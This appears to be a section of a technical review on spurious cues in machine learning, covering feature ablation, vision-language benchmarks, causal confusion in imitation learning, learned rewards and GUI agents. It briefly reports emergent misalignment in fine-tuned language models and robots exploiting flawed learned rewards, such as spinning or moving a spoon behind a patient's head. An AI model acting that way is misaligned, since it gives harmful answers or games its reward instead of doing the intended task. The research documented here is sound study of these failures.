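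Sparse Feature Circuits (Marks et al., 2024) trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The paper ranked the model's internal features by their effect on the classifier, and a person inspected 67 of them and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession. Switching those features off and retraining the classifier raised accuracy on balanced data from about 62% to 93%, and worst-group accuracy from about 24% to 89%. This took 67 human judgements for the whole dataset and no balanced training data. However, the classifier and the spurious cue were simple, and the method depended on the person recognising which features represented gender.

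Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea while a language model itself is being trained. The developer first finds directions in the model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, either with a sparse autoencoder or with a standard statistical method, principal component analysis. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, every activation $h$ becomes

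$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

during fine-tuning. Later layers can't use what has been removed, so training has to lower the loss in some other way. The developer takes the projection out again when training ends.

One test examined emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing the unwanted directions during training reduced such answers about tenfold in models of up to 32 billion parameters, with little loss of performance on the training task. This method is much closer to current practice than a penalty on BERT. Like a mask, it removes only what someone has identified, and the model may represent the same concept along other directions.

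Removal can also destroy useful information. *UNMASK* tested LEACE, which erases a feature from a model's representation with a similar projection. Erasing the verified shortcuts lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points but raised worst-group accuracy on the toxicity data from 59.0% to 65.4%. One likely reason for the difference is that negation and shared words affect whether one sentence implies another, while a person's gender has no bearing on the duties described in a biography.

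### Vision-language models

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used questions about pictures to test whether models trained on enormous collections of pictures and text still rely on spurious cues. Training on so much data might be expected to prevent this, since few cues hold across all of it. A model that relies on such a cue might say that a person carrying ski poles is skiing when the person is walking.

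The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o then picked 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might explain, and people accepted 194 of these. For each accepted error, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. They kept the 124 cases where the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

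All 15 models the researchers tested did worse on the 124 original pictures than random guessing, which would score 40.7%; the best model scored 37.9%. These results exaggerate the models' weakness, because the researchers chose pictures that had misled GPT-4o, and models with similar training data probably make similar mistakes. The generated images with the cue are a somewhat fairer test. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0% on them and o4-mini 51.5%, compared with 85.5% and 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same sources. But the researchers selected these images for difficulty too, so the gap shows that the models can be misled, not how often it happens in normal use.

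Telling GPT-4o to watch for spurious features raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by two points. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on some of the cues and tested them on others. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, in that order.

| Fine-tuned on | Original pictures with unseen cues | Ordinary questions |
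|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 / 35.2 | 73.4 / 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 / 34.4 | 71.2 / 79.8 |
| Original pictures with cues | 59.2 / 45.6 | 66.5 / 81.4 |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0 / 78.4 | 56.8 / 67.2 |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2 / 64.8 | 64.7 / 74.5 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of ignoring distracting cues, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because the models need shortcuts to do well. But the models could instead have learned a new shortcut, avoiding the obvious answer, because the most conspicuous thing in every fine-tuning image with a cue suggests the wrong answer. This shortcut would work on unseen cues and fail on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing in ordinary questions should discourage it, and did recover about half of the lost accuracy. Testing the fine-tuned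 models on the matching images without the cue would help to separate the two explanations.

The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, so its scores don't cover the models of late 2026. Its training also used only answers, with no annotations marking the ski poles as irrelevant, so the experiment doesn't show whether such annotations would have prevented the loss on ordinary questions.

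## Agents that learn from demonstrations and rewards

Relying on a spurious cue is more harmful for an agent, such as a robot or a driving program, than for a classifier, because an agent's actions help determine what it sees next, while a classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture it receives. The earlier example of causal confusion, in which an agent learns to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on, comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). The paper compares two imagined networks trained by behavioural cloning, which means copying an expert's actions. Both fit the expert's driving closely, but only the one with the dashboard hidden drives well on the road.

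Suppose the recording has 10,000 frames, and the expert brakes 25 times for 20 frames each. The light in each frame shows whether the expert was braking in the frame before. A network that brakes whenever the light is on disagrees with the expert only in the first frame of each braking episode and the first frame after it. That is 50 errors, or an accuracy of 99.5%, and new recordings of the expert would give the same figure. But when the network drives, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes and the light never comes on. The network needed to learn when to start braking, but its errors on the 25 frames in which the expert did so lowered its accuracy by only 0.25 percentage points.

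The expert brakes in 95% of the frames in which the light is on. If someone switched the light on by hand, the expert would still brake only 5% of the time, as in the recording overall. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) writes this difference as

$$P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on}) \gg P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on})) = P(\text{brake}),$$

where $do$ means setting the light rather than observing it. Behavioural cloning learns the left-hand side, but a driver needs the right-hand side.

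### Evidence from games and simulated driving

De Haan and colleagues created a similar cue in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. The imitators predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the cue either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never performed well. In Pong, the network with the cue had a lower validation loss and a lower game score than the network without it.

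As an example of a naturally occurring cue, de Haan and colleagues cite driving results from Wang and colleagues. A network that also received the car's recent positions predicted expert driving better than one that did not, but it had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation). The recent positions reveal what the driver just did, so causal confusion is a likely explanation, although nobody tested it by removing only that information. Masking the positions would not help much, because they also show how fast the car is moving.

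Their remedy is to find the mask by experiment. They train one network with randomly chosen input features hidden, so that it can act on any subset of them. They then let it act with different subsets and use the total reward to estimate which features to keep. On the two control tasks, this found the correct features within tens of attempts. On images, the method first needs a second network to separate the picture into distinct features. It also requires letting bad policies act, which is acceptable in Pong but not on a road. A person who knows that braking causes the light to come on can supply the same mask without letting a bad policy drive.

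### The same fault in learned rewards

Many agents learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, a score for how well they are doing. When nobody can write down the reward, a network can learn it from people's choices between pairs of trajectories, which are recordings of behaviour. The usual model is

$$P(\tau_B \text{ preferred to } \tau_A) = \frac{\exp r(\tau_B)}{\exp r(\tau_A) + \exp r(\tau_B)},$$

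where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward for trajectory $\tau$.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) learned rewards from 52,326 simulated preferences for each of three robot tasks. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward used to generate the preferences.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
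|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing agent a higher score than the successful one, so the failures came from the reward and not from poor optimisation.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. Joint speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data, and the learned reward had come to depend on it. Suppose a reward adds 0.1 per unit of speed, and speeds in the training data stay below 1. Speed then adds at most 0.1 per step, rarely enough to change which trajectory looks better. But an agent that spins at a speed of 50 gains 5 per step. A soft explanation penalty that leaves a small gradient on a spurious feature may be good enough for a classifier, but an agent can amplify the effect of that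 gradient by pushing the feature far outside its usual range.

Removing joint speeds and other irrelevant features from the input greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help the feeding robot, whose reward had a different flaw. Nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the reward relied on the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. Moving the spoon behind the patient's head therefore scored better than feeding the patient. Masking could not fix this because the spoon's position is a core feature. Marking too much as irrelevant can also severely reduce performance. In a separate set of runs, hiding the food particles from the reward network cut feeding success from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents.

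Tien and colleagues suggest asking people which features are spurious, but they did not test this. They tried penalising the agent for leaving the range of the training data, but performance got worse. Even a correct reward is not always enough. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of fetching it.

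### Marking objects in a game

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presents EXPAND, a method in which a trainer gives feedback while an agent learns. The trainer watches a replay, labels actions good or bad, and selects the relevant objects. Detection software draws boxes around objects and tracks them from frame to frame, so the trainer mostly has to deselect the irrelevant ones.

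The agent has a network that estimates $Q(s, a)$, the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. EXPAND makes $g$ copies of each marked state, with everything outside the selected boxes blurred to different degrees, and penalises changes in the estimates for all $K$ actions:

$$L_I = \frac{1}{gK}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\sum_{a} \big|\,Q(s, a) - Q(f_i(s), a)\,\big|,$$

where $f_i(s)$ is the $i$-th blurred copy. (The paper's formula for the blur affects the selected boxes instead of the rest, which contradicts its description and is presumably a misprint.) A second loss makes an action the trainer called good score highest, and pushes a bad action that scores highest below the next best. EXPAND applies this loss to both the original and the blurred states. Like the training on changed inputs described earlier, it needs no input gradients.

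The tests used a small taxi game and four Atari games. In the taxi game and Pong, EXPAND reached near-optimal play with 35% fewer samples than agents that received only good-or-bad feedback. In the driving game Enduro, it needed 80,000 steps to reach a score that another feedback method reached in 120,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, it did no better than the same agent without marks. Blurring whole frames did not help, which suggests that the location of the marks mattered. Blurring random regions would have been a better control.

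A loss that matched the agent's attention map to the marks failed on all five tasks. Guan and colleagues suspect that it conflicted with the search for reward. GABRIL's similar loss for gaze worked, but its agents copied a fixed set of expert actions, which is a more stable form of training.

In these tests, already trained agents judged the actions and hand-written programs marked the objects. People took part only in Enduro, with three runs per method. In 30 minutes, they gave an average of 2,026 judgements with marks and 2,405 without, so marking took little extra time. The agent still learned faster with the marks. But faster learning doesn't show that an agent relies less on a shortcut, and none of the games had a known spurious cue, although de Haan and colleagues had already made versions of Pong and Enduro that did.

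### Asking which feature decided a preference

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, use people's marks as evidence about the reward, without a penalty. Their reward for a self-driving car is a weighted sum of seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. The person sees two trajectories, says which is better, and then says which feature was most responsible. The model of the second answer is

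$$P(f \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\theta_f\,|\Delta\Phi_f|\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\beta\,\theta_j\,|\Delta\Phi_j|\big)},$$

where $\theta_f$ is the weight of feature $f$, $\Delta\Phi_f$ is the difference between the trajectories in that feature, and a higher $\beta$ means more reliable answers. After each answer, Bayes' rule updates the probability of every candidate set of weights.

Suppose trajectory A keeps one unit further from other cars and one unit closer to the centre of the lane than B, and the person prefers A. One candidate reward counts only distance from other cars, with a weight of 1, and another counts only lane position. The preference fits both equally well, and this kind of ambiguity produces reward confusion. If the person then answers one extra question by naming distance, and $\beta$ is 2.5, the probability of the first reward rises from 50% to about 92%.

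In simulations with 20 different true rewards, the extra question about features led to more accurate rewards for the same number of queries, even when the simulated people made mistakes. In a user study, 10 people answered 20 queries of each type. They then compared the resulting driving in 10 new situations and chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. Part of this advantage may come from easier comparisons. For feature questions, the software picks trajectories that differ in only a few features, and people in a pilot study compared such pairs more reliably.

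Basu and colleagues' study is the only agent study in this section in which people supplied all the marks for the main test with users. But it had no known spurious cue, and the researchers chose and named every feature, so the method can't correct reliance on anything outside their list. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) treats the features people mention in a description as the relevant ones and makes extra training examples by swapping the others. According to the paper, this is likely to be harder with text, where irrelevant features are difficult to swap.

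### Masks inferred from an instruction

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be a likely choice. With few demonstrations, many rewards fit. For example, a robot arm that curves around a laptop may be avoiding the laptop, approaching a person or just moving in curves. The robot's user may find it easier to say "stay away from the laptop" than to mark features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to turn such instructions into masks.

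The state has 19 numbers, which give the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, the objects and the person. GPT-4o reads the instruction and decides which of them matter. With $A_j = 1$ for an irrelevant number, the added loss is

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{s \in \tau}\sum_{j=1}^{19} A_j\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|,$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $s^{(j)}$ is the state with random noise between 0 and 1 added to the $j$-th number.

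The task was to hand over a coffee mug. In simulation, a preference could favour, oppose or ignore each of five features, such as distance from the laptop, which gives 242 possible preferences. The researchers trained on 40 of them and tested on 30 others after brief further training. They measured how often the learned reward scored the better of two trajectories higher. A reward that used the instruction without a mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match Masked IRL.

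Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with GPT-4o's. Hwang and colleagues think that GPT-4o's masks sometimes hid numbers that the reward depended on. But in a separate test with simple, clear instructions, its masks had a recall of 100% and a precision of 79%, which suggests that they kept every relevant number and some irrelevant ones. GPT-4o may have made different mistakes on the more complex preferences. For vague instructions such as "stay away", precision was only 53%. It rose to 71% when a second model, GPT-5, guessed what the user meant by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path.

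The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences from two experts, who guided a real robot arm by hand. They then used each learned reward to choose the best of a set of recorded trajectories. The loss in true reward, compared with the best possible choice, was 45% lower with GPT-4o's masks than without masks, and 59% lower with perfect masks based on the known true preferences. This is useful evidence that the masks improve decisions. But the robot could choose only among existing trajectories, so it could not find an extreme one, as Tien and colleagues' spinning robot did. The misleading correlations arose from the limited data and were not planted, and no person supplied any of the masks.

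### Attribution constraints on a screen-using agent

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, applied an attribution constraint to AgentCPM-GUI, a multimodal language model that operates Android phones. The model receives a screenshot and a request, writes out its reasoning and gives the coordinates of a click. The data were 936 single clicks. For each click, a person had drawn a box around the correct button or icon, which serves as the constraint's permitted region.

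The attribution method, EAGLE, divides the screenshot into regions and searches for a small set that supports the model's output when the rest is hidden. It adds one region at a time and ranks those it picks first as most influential. It covers the written reasoning and the click together. The main loss is

$$L_{\text{deviation}} = \sum_i F(v_i)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\phi(v_i, H_i) < \tau\big],$$

where $v_i$ is the top-ranked region for screenshot $i$, $F(v_i)$ measures how well that region alone supports the output, and $\phi$ is its overlap with the box $H_i$. If the overlap is at least $\tau$, there is no penalty. A second loss limits how much lower-ranked regions outside the box can add. Training applies these losses every five steps, and only to examples the model already gets right with high confidence.

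The main text describes the method this way, but an appendix gives a different procedure for the click task. That procedure checks the top two regions and adds an undefined penalty, so it isn't clear exactly what the researchers ran.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks inside the correct box | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Average distance from the box | 94.7 | 78.6 |
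| Attribution falls on the correct box | 81.5% | 86.2% |

The percentages fit a test set of 65 screenshots, which would make the gain three more correct clicks. The third row uses the same attribution method as the training, so it isn't an independent check. Chen and colleagues did not plant a spurious cue, identify a natural one or change the screenshots to test for one. They also didn't try boxes in the wrong places.

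The correct click already provides nearly all the information that the box does, so the box adds little about which cues to ignore. The box may also exclude evidence the agent needs. For example, to choose between "OK" and "Cancel", an agent has to read the question above the buttons, which is outside the box.

The method also slows training. In the researchers' image experiments, each pass through the data took up to 11 times as long as in ordinary fine-tuning. Every task in the agent test was a single click, so a mistake never changed the next screen. This makes the test more like classification than the work of an agent that has to complete a whole task.
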